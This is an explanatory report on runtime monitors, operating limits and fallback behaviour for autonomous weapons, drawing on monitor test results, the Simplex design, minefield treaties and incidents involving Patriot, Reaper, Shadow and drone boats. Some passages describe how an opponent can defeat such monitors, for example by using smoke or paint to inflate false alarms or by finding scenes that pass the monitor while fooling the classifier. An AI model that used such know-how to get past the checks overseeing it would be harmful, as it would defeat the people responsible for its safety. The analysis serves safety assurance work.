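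Distance alone can miss slow change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single odd inputs from a shift in the data as a whole. In late autumn, each frame from the boat's camera might pass even though the average has moved a long way since summer. A monitor that averages over hundreds of frames can detect the shift, but only after collecting them.

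A second approach is to train several models on the same task, with different starting values or different samples of the data, and compare their answers. The models tend to agree where training examples were plentiful and often diverge in unfamiliar conditions. If four models classify an object as a trawler and a fifth classifies it as a warship, the disagreement is a reason for the monitor to stop the pursuit. However, models trained on the same photographs can have the same weaknesses and agree on the wrong answer.

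Software can fail to find what it needs in an image even when the image lies inside the design domain and causes no disagreement between models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this problem in a neural network that locates the corners of a runway. The monitor breaks the network's internal signals into components and sorts them into those that follow the runway itself and those that follow haze, colour or lighting. If too few of the runway components are active, the system discards the answer.

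### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the machine stops. Conformal prediction sets that threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose engineers hold back 99 ordinary missions that played no part in training, and give each a score for how strange it looks. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new ordinary mission then makes a hundred. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank from first to hundredth, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent. In general, with n held-back examples and an accepted false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is the score with rank

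k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score or on the shape of the data. With a useless score it still holds, but the monitor detects almost nothing.

The 5 per cent limit applies to how often the monitor wrongly stops an ordinary mission, and does not guarantee how many real exits it will catch. The limit is also an average across missions. If five-sixths of missions take place by day and the monitor wrongly stops 1 per cent of those, it can wrongly stop a quarter of the night missions and still meet the limit overall.

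The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old missions and the new one would not change their probabilities. This assumption can fail if all the held-back missions took place in summer and the new one takes place in winter. It also fails when an opponent deliberately chooses a place, hour and camouflage that the munition handles badly. The new mission then differs from the 99 before it, and its rank among them is no longer a matter of chance.

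The opponent can exploit this by using smoke or odd paint to raise the scores of missions that would have gone well, so that the monitor stops half of them instead of one in twenty. The opponent can also search for a scene that scores as ordinary but still fools the classifier, which the guarantee does not cover. Fresh battlefield data helps with both problems until the opponent changes tactics again, but more peacetime data does not. Richard and colleagues' review of military testing, discussed above, recommends expiry conditions for test evidence. A monitor's threshold needs them at least as much as the system it monitors.

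### How well monitors do in tests

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the software on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of runways it had not seen. The software made an error on 20 per cent of the test images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach corridor in the design domain. The second flagged extreme values of brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. The third compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

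| Monitor | Software's errors caught | Correct results wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The combination rejected 41 per cent of all the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, only slightly better than the 41 per cent that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. Among the images that passed, the error rate fell only from 20 to 18 per cent. These figures slightly understate the first monitor's performance, because an aircraft outside the approach corridor has left its domain even if the software finds the runway. The third monitor was the most selective, catching about as many errors as the others with less than half the false rejections.

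The team then degraded the images. In heavy fog, the image-property monitor caught 96 per cent of the errors but also rejected 94 per cent of the correct results. With medium defocus blur, it rejected every image. With a medium blur resembling frosted glass, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems using such monitors are still available too rarely for safety-critical use.

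Christensen and colleagues tested their method for deriving a domain from recorded data on two systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and one by turning. They built the domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, and used conformal prediction to set thresholds that should wrongly exclude 10 per cent of valid conditions. They then tried the method on a million artificial conditions that they knew to be inside or outside the true domain. Fewer than one in a hundred of the conditions it accepted lay outside, which implies that it detected more than 97 per cent of the outside conditions. But it also rejected 41 per cent of the valid conditions for the first system and 54 per cent for the second.

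The gap between 10 per cent and those figures illustrates a failure of exchangeability. Christensen and colleagues drew half of the test conditions evenly from the full range of each parameter plus a small margin, so they included many combinations that the records barely covered. The monitor's false alarms rose to at least four times the planned rate even though nobody was trying to fool it.

Christensen and colleagues got more encouraging results in a further experiment, in which they cut a region out of the climbing system's records and checked whether the method would treat it as forbidden. The method rejected 95.8 per cent of new points in that region, while a surface wrapped tightly around the remaining records rejected only 45 per cent. Once the method had examples from the region, it rejected 99.45 per cent, so known bad conditions are well worth recording.

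Valentin and colleagues report a score of 0.96 for their monitor on an artificial dataset. This means that, given a good image and a bad one, it would rank the bad one as more suspicious 96 times in a hundred. That is a strong result, but the score isn't tied to a specific threshold, so we can't use it to calculate how many needless stops the monitor would cause.

### Why a good monitor may stop mostly good missions

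Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions and 20 of them leave their operating domain. Suppose also that its monitor performs much better than most of those above, catching 95 per cent of the exits and wrongly stopping 5 per cent of the other missions.

| | Monitor stops the mission | Monitor lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 missions that leave the domain | 19 | 1 |
| 980 missions that stay inside | 49 | 931 |

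Only 19 of the 68 stops, or 28 per cent, are needed. The monitor performs as specified, but ordinary missions are so much more common that false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber the exits. For needed stops to be the majority, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 2 per cent. If 200 of the 1,000 missions left the domain, the same monitor would make 190 needed stops and 40 needless ones. Wiesbrock demonstrated the same effect of proportions with cats and dogs. A trial with a high proportion of difficult cases will therefore make a monitor look far more useful than it will in service.

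The 5 per cent also has to hold for a whole mission, during which the monitor may check thousands of times. If the checks were independent, a forty-minute mission with one check per second would allow a false alarm in only about one check in 47,000. Successive images resemble each other, so the real requirement is less strict, but a monitor that wrongly rejects a third of single images is still far from meeting it. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the machine stops, but waiting for three more checks takes three seconds, which at 50 metres per second adds 150 metres to the geofence margin.

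A commander in this position has understandable reasons to switch the monitor off. Each needless stop means a missed target or an unwatched stretch of coast. The benefit is hard to see, because a mission that ends early looks much the same whether or not it was about to go wrong. With the monitor off, 20 exits go undetected instead of one. If one undetected exit in ten leads to an accident, the 19 needed stops prevent about two accidents, while the monitor interrupts 68 missions. Those accidents might have killed villagers or started a crisis with a neighbouring country, but the commander answers for the missions every week.

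A second check before stopping can reduce the pressure. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the real exits and dismisses 80 per cent of the false alarms. The force would then have about 17 needed stops, 10 needless ones and 3 missed exits. Many commanders would accept that, though it triples the number of missed exits. These figures also depend on the two checks failing for different reasons, so radar or a fresh report from a scout would be a better second check than another camera, which would be affected by the same fog. The other way to keep a sensitive monitor switched on is to make each alarm less disruptive, which depends on what the machine does after it detects an exit.

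## What should a weapon do when it reaches its limits?

No single fallback is safe for every machine. Stopping to wait suits a patrol boat but not a munition in the air, and if a ship's air-defence gun stops firing during an attack, the crew may be killed. Before launch, planners therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of machine, and often for each way it can exceed its limits.

The choice also affects how many false alarms a force can tolerate. In the example above, the monitor needlessly stopped 49 of the 1,000 missions. If the weapon circles for five minutes each time while an operator checks the pictures, those stops add about four hours of flying in total. If it self-destructs instead, the force loses 49 munitions.

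### What each fallback costs

The mildest fallback is to hold fire and carry on. It suits situations where only the targets fall outside the weapon's limits. For example, if the patrol boat meets vessels unlike any in its training photographs, it can lock its gun and keep patrolling and reporting. Locking the gun is not enough if the boat has lost track of its position, because it may still cross a border.

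Asking an operator brings in human judgement, but it needs enough time and a working link, so it can't be the fallback when the link is lost. Even when the link works, the operator may be busy. A request for help therefore needs a deadline and another fallback if no reply comes by then.

Returning to base saves the machine, but it requires fuel, a fairly accurate position and a route where friendly air defences won't shoot at it. It also brings a possibly faulty weapon back towards its own side, and an enemy who follows it can find the base.

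Circling gives a jammed link or a lost satellite signal time to come back, but it burns fuel and makes an aircraft an easy target. Landing or surfacing stops the machine, but may let the enemy capture it or leave it in somebody's way.

Disarming stops the warhead from detonating as designed. It takes little to do and can sometimes be reversed, so it combines well with the other fallbacks. However, the airframe still carries the explosive and may be moving at 50 metres per second as it comes down. Self-destruction leaves no working weapon behind and prevents the enemy from learning its secrets, but it scatters fragments and is irreversible.

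A fallback should not rely on whatever has just failed. If one of the munitions over the headland loses satellite navigation and steers for its disposal area, 18 kilometres away, with the 30-degree compass error described above, it will miss by about nine kilometres. A planner can allow for this by choosing a disposal area large enough to reach on a rough heading.

### Five machines

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a vehicle's natural resting condition depends on its type. Ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest somewhere safe. Fixed-wing aircraft can't, but they can fly a safe circle, and spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. Choosing a safe condition is more complicated when the vehicle carries weapons or faces an enemy.

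| Machine | Fallback that usually suits it | What can make it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Circle while trying to restore the link, then return; land if it has rotors | Low fuel, enemy fire, people below |
| Patrol boat | Lock the gun, leave the shipping lane, hold position | Engine failure; a current of 1 m/s carries it about 22 km in six hours |
| Undersea vehicle | Surface, fix its position and call | Ships or ice overhead, capture |
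| Munition in flight | Break off, disarm, come down in a place chosen beforehand | No empty place within range |
| Ship's air defence | Keep firing under narrower rules and leave other decisions to the crew | A missile arrives before the crew decides |

An underwater vehicle can surface even if its motor and computer have failed, because it can drop a weight and float up. But a vehicle watching an enemy port would reveal itself by surfacing, so in shallow water its operators may prefer it to settle on the bottom and wait.

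Air defence is the case in which stopping can be the most dangerous option. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that the ship's radar first detects at 20 kilometres arrives in 67 seconds. Suppose that holding fire against a real missile costs M lives on average, that firing at a harmless aircraft costs C lives, and that p is the chance that the object is a missile. Firing then loses fewer lives if

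p × M > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + M).

Suppose M is 30. If the target might instead be an airliner carrying 150 people, the gun should fire only when p is above 83 per cent. If it might be a light aircraft carrying two, the gun should fire when p is above 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out the law and the risk of starting a war, but it shows that neither firing nor holding fire is the safe default in every case. If a monitor stops the gun from firing whenever the target's identity is unclear, the crew will sometimes die in an attack that the gun could have stopped.

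Brettin and colleagues, writing about remotely driven cars, call a system fail-safe if it stops working after a fault but stays in a safe state, and fail-degraded if it stays safe and keeps working, but less well. A ship's air defence should be fail-degraded wherever possible. For example, if its identification equipment fails, the gun might keep engaging targets, but only those flying low and faster than any airliner.

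### Minimal risk is not always low risk

The SAE standard defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which the system or a person brings the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin and colleagues explain why this condition may not be a safe state. A safe state has to keep the risk below an accepted level, whereas "minimal" means only that the risk is the lowest of the options available at the time, even if all of them are bad.

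Even stopping may be a poor option. Members of the same team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues add that a car that stops without examining its surroundings is not performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

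The same problem is worse for a munition that is over a town when its battery is almost empty. It can pick the least crowded street to come down on, but it can no longer reach a safe state. Its planners should have planned the mission so that it could always reach one.

### The recoverable set

A fallback has to start while it can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. They therefore separate the acceptable states, in which the machine is breaking no safety rule, from the smaller set of states it can recover from.

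Write A for the acceptable states, B for the safe states and T for the time the fallback takes. A state x includes position, speed, heading and fuel. The recoverable set is

R is the set of starting states from which the fallback keeps the system in A until time T and has it in B at time T.

B must consist of states in which the system can remain, as a car can remain parked. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so circling merely delays a munition's need to find a safe state.

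An attack takes a munition out of R. Suppose it dives at 50 metres per second, 60 degrees below the horizontal, and its fallback is to pull up. The pull-up starts after half a second, during which the munition loses 22 metres of height. It then curves upwards with a net acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. The radius of the curve is 50² / 20 = 125 metres, and levelling out costs another

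125 × (1 − cos 60°) ≈ 63 m.

Below about 85 metres the munition can no longer pull up, and it hits the ground about two seconds later. If a bus stops beside the target in those two seconds, the munition can only disarm. During the rest of the mission, planners can and should keep the operating domain inside R, with a margin for the time the monitor needs to detect an exit. The geofence margins above are a simple example.

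### The Simplex design

The Simplex design uses the recoverable set to make it safer to run software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller, such as a learned program, normally steers the machine, and a simple controller that engineers have verified can carry out the fallback. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the machine would still be in R after one more step under the complex controller. If it would not, the simple controller takes over.

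The computer scientist Lui Sha, who originated the design, sums it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a small verified program checks that the result is in order and that no items have changed. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however badly the fast program performs.

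Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and new, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The 777 should therefore fly only in conditions that the backup can handle.

This approach is attractive for learned systems because the safety argument doesn't depend on the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification, though they still want some evidence that the controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends a Simplex layer, because complete verification of realistic learning systems is still infeasible.

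The main drawback is that the simple controller may take over too early. Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly, so they use a smaller region that they know lies inside it. The smaller that region is, the more often the machine abandons work it could have finished. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these early takeovers by analysing several backup controllers in advance and fitting the region to current conditions while the machine runs. They tested this on a wheeled robot following a path under a learned controller. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

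Another approach is to simulate the fallback afresh during the mission. This works better when conditions change, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. A pull-up lasts a few seconds and is easy to predict, whereas a ten-minute flight to a disposal area depends on the wind along the whole route.

Damage can also invalidate the calculation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how the machine moves, so a backup designed for the intact machine no longer works. A munition with a hole in its wing turns more slowly, so its actual recoverable set is smaller than the one in its software. This matters more for weapons than for most machines because weapons get shot at.

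Most importantly, the design protects only conditions that a simple program can check, and such a program cannot check whether a transmitter is a real radar. When there is doubt about a target, the obvious fallback is not to attack. That is simple to verify and does little harm in the case of a loitering munition, but a ship that holds fire while under attack may be badly damaged or sunk.

### Jets that pull themselves up

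The best-documented military system of this type is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. The pilot corresponds to the complex controller in the Simplex architecture, the part that nobody can verify.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. At that rate, it would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

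By April 2022 the US Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed, which leaves at least 13 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an apparently older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. About two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s carried the system.

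In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system, which it helped develop, can prevent 98 per cent of those F-16 deaths. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy is also adopting the system for its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the trials resembled real flying, that record supports a failure rate below about one in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. (With no failures in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.)

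Pilots who fly low on purpose would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them, so Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act. It can wait because mountains don't move, nobody disguises them, and pulling up is almost always the right response. It is rarely so clear when a weapon has left its operating domain or what it should do next. An enemy can disguise a target, and the best response may change from one minute to the next.

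### Rockets that destroy themselves

Space rockets are a case where self-destruction is a reasonable fallback. On many American launches, an onboard computer has replaced the safety officer who used to send the destruct command by radio. The computer calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment and compares the result with limits that engineers loaded before the flight. If the rocket breaks those limits, the computer ends the flight, on some rockets by setting off charges that tear the tanks open.

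This works because launch operators create the safe state before launch, by clearing ships and aircraft from the area where debris is likely to fall. A brigade can do the same for its munitions by choosing a disposal area at sea and checking that it is empty, but the brigade can't clear a town on the enemy's side of the front.

Destruction can also be slower than planned. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the charges fired, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later, according to the company's chief executive, Elon Musk. A false alarm can also destroy a working vehicle. In May 2017, safety officers ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, which was flying normally, because misconfigured ground equipment had lost data from the rocket.

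### Mines and torpedoes that become harmless

Navies have needed fallbacks for unattended weapons for more than a century. A sea mine explodes when something touches it, even long after the crew that laid it has left. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed.

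Each rule specifies a way a weapon can leave its operating domain and what it must do then. The rule for anchored mines can be met without a computer. A designer can fit a switch in the firing circuit that the pull of the mooring cable holds closed. If the cable snaps, the mine leaves its operating domain, and the loss of tension opens the switch and disarms it.

The rule for torpedoes does not cover a torpedo that turns round before it has passed any target. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it.

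The convention was also weak as law. States without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the treaty, finds that partly for this reason it has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also doesn't cover influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The history still concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

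Land mines got numerical limits in 1996. The *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, belongs to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, an entry in its treaty register. Its technical annex requires two fallbacks in every anti-personnel mine that an aircraft, gun or rocket delivers:

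- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- A back-up must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 per cent of cases, because 10 per cent × 1 per cent = 0.1 per cent. The protocol defines deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. This is a good back-up, because a battery runs down even if the mine's electronics are broken.

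These requirements are narrower than they look. For anti-vehicle mines delivered by air or artillery, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate. It excludes anti-ship mines. Governments could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The percentages apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a state can formally comply through tests. A mine that no longer works as a mine still contains its explosive.

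### Failure rates in the desert

American forces used self-destructing mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol. Most types had timers for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days and, as a backup, a battery that was supposed to run out within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, compared the promised reliability with what clearance teams found.

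The Defense Department said the mines' self-destruct mechanism was 99.99 per cent reliable. It reported using about 118,000 of the mines, which implies about 12 duds in the whole war. The American company CMS reported finding 1,977 duds while clearing one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait.

| Basis | Share that fails to self-destruct | Duds expected from 118,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's claim | 0.01% | 12 |
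| US Army field manual | 2–5% | 2,360–5,900 |
| Amended Protocol II's 30-day limit | 10% | 11,800 |

Even if every American mine had landed in that one sector, 1,977 duds would mean a failure rate of 1.7 per cent. The real rate was probably higher, unless forces used more mines than they recorded. A rate of 1.7 per cent is at least 170 times the official figure, but it is consistent with the Army's own manual and may well fall within the treaty's 30-day limit.

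The Department of Defense said the audit contained factual inaccuracies. It suspected that the clearance teams had misidentified some items, and one discrepancy supports this. The company counted 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although the department had recorded firing only 432. GAO could not resolve the difference. But excluding all 746 still leaves a count of 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number. The department's own manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate.

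Later Army tests also found much higher failure rates than the official rate. A study in 2000 found dud rates for RAAM mines of over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still explode. Most failures of a fallback may therefore be harmless, and a single failure rate is a poor measure of danger unless dangerous failures are counted separately.

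The official figure was backed by tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years. None remained live afterwards, which, taken alone, supports a failure rate below one in 22,000. The gap probably arose because the proving ground covered only some of the conditions in which forces used the mines (in the terms used earlier, P extended beyond D). According to Army manuals, self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, and in Kuwait the wind kept burying and uncovering them.

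Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets, showed a similar gap. The department had expected 2 to 4 per cent of the bomblets to be duds. GAO cites bomb-disposal specialists' rough, hurried estimates of at least 15 to 20 per cent for some Army types, and 40 per cent for Air Force types in one area, where they did not work well in soft sand.

Comparing the Kuwaiti count with the treaty's limit of one in 1,000 is harder, because the teams worked long after the 120 days had passed and nobody established how many of the 1,977 could still function as mines. Some staff believed they had seen duds explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. In a separate test, an anti-tank mine failed to go off when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it. A mine like that could meet the 120-day limit and still kill someone who picked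 it up.

The mines' unreliability also changed how American forces fought. Air crews often failed to report where they had dropped mines, and ground units ended up driving through their own side's minefields. Service records attribute no American casualties to American mines, though many explosions had no known cause. A joint report after the war found that commanders had been reluctant to use the mines for fear of killing their own troops. Bomb-disposal procedures also allowed for failure, requiring teams to wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, before approaching a dud air-dropped mine, and then normally to blow it up where it lay.

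## How have such limits failed, by accident and under attack?

In the best-known accidents, the fallback usually either failed along with the limit or worked as designed but created a new danger. An enemy can cause the same failures on purpose, mainly by interfering with a machine's radio link or its estimate of its position. Defences exist, but they cost money and reduce flexibility, and commanders in wartime have strong reasons to loosen limits.

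### A limit that included a friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, one Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles. Its rules also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own transmissions. Its computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and their failure to answer an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

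In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its path matched the stored profile, and it didn't answer the identification query. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it most likely didn't answer because its identification equipment had lost power, a failure that might not show up in the cockpit.

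The fallback was the judgement of the Patriot's crew, who had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system, and had focused that training on generic threats rather than false alarms.

The Patriot never left its operating limits, so a runtime monitor could have checked every criterion and found nothing wrong. The profile was broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a fighter coming in to land matched it. The Cove, a professional site run by the Australian Army, draws the lesson that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them". The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known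 to have.

A second identification code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have saved the Tornado, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. If the Tornado's equipment had lost power completely, it would not have answered a query for that code either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

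Two similar incidents happened within two weeks. South of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. A Patriot then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

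Human pilots may also cause accidents like these. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a pilot on board, of shooting them down. All six Americans survived.

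### Three aircraft that lost their links

In September 2009, operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was supposed to stay inside Afghan airspace. A drone that loses its link normally follows instructions stored before take-off, but this one held a course towards Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) describes repeated failed attempts to regain control, after which the Air Force sent an F-15E from Bagram to hit the Reaper with a missile. The Reaper crashed into a mountainside. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*.

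The last fallback was a crewed aircraft. That was feasible for one expensive drone above empty mountains, but no air force could spare a fighter for each of several hundred cheap drones.

In the second case, on 2 August 2010, operators lost the link to a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off to fly a programmed route near the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributes this to a software error combined with a user's action. The helicopter was supposed to return to base if it lost the link, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew 32 kilometres the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the loss of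 contact at about 20 minutes and the distance from the city at about 40 miles. The Navy found a software anomaly that had let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures, and wrote a fix.

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance drone that its ground station can control out to about 77 miles. It lost its link almost at once. Its software can return it to the launch point when that happens, but Stars and Stripes reported that it flew about 630 miles and that a hiker found it on 9 February in a tree outside Denver. By then the Army had searched near the launch site and concluded that the aircraft had probably broken up there.

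Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, told the newspaper that the return program might have failed and left the Shadow flying on its last heading. The radar track doesn't quite fit that explanation, because it shows the aircraft flying east into New Mexico and then, after the link was lost, turning sharply north. Radar lost it after five hours and ten minutes, when it had covered about 400 miles at an average of 77 miles an hour. At that speed the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours. The total is close to the nine hours a Shadow can fly, so it may simply have run out of fuel.

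A lost link is one of the easiest exits from an operating domain to detect. In the last two cases, the weak point seems to have been the stored program that should have brought the aircraft home. Such programs rarely run. The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours, but the return program's failure rate depends on how many times it had run. If Fire Scouts had lost their links twenty times, one failure would mean a failure rate of 5 per cent.

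A separate flight-ending device like NASA's Safeguard would probably have brought the Shadow down near Fort Huachuca. It is less clear that such a device should bring down a helicopter over the Maryland suburbs, where it could hit people on the ground.

### Boats that stopped

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril software. As far as outsiders can tell, the limit allowed a boat to proceed only on instructions its software accepted. The boats rejected their inputs and idled as designed, which left them drifting among the other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts the Wall Street Journal investigation that reported the incident.

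The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in the follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril said a software fault had forced crews to tow in several boats, and that testing resumed after a fix.

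Even "several" stalled boats suggest a shared cause. If each boat independently had a 1 per cent chance of stalling, five or more of the thirty would stall together in fewer than one in 80,000 exercises. Identical software makes simultaneous stalls far more likely, so planners have to assess the danger of all the boats stopping at once as well as the danger of one stopping.

Two other trials that summer show that a stopped boat can be dangerous. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, and rescuers had to get the captain out of the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures combined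 with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment.

Idling is thus a safe state only if other traffic can avoid the boat and the engine stays off. The boat needs a waiting area clear of other vessels, like the one the imaginary patrol boat headed for, and an engine shutoff switch that a tow crew can reach and software cannot override.

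### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

The largest set of cases began in March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic. Ukraine says it chooses routes that keep the danger to its Baltic allies low. On 23 March a drone crashed in Lithuania, and two days later others came down in Latvia and Estonia, so any fallback the drones carried did not keep them out of the neighbours' airspace. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) gives Russian electronic interference as the likely trigger.

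Most of the stray drones did no damage, but the political effects were large. After one hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia in May, the prime minister fired the defence minister over weak air defences and then had to resign too (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia, the first time the alliance's Baltic air patrol had fired a missile in defence, according to *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (Reuters, 2026). Jets took off again on 11 November after at least four more drones strayed in (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

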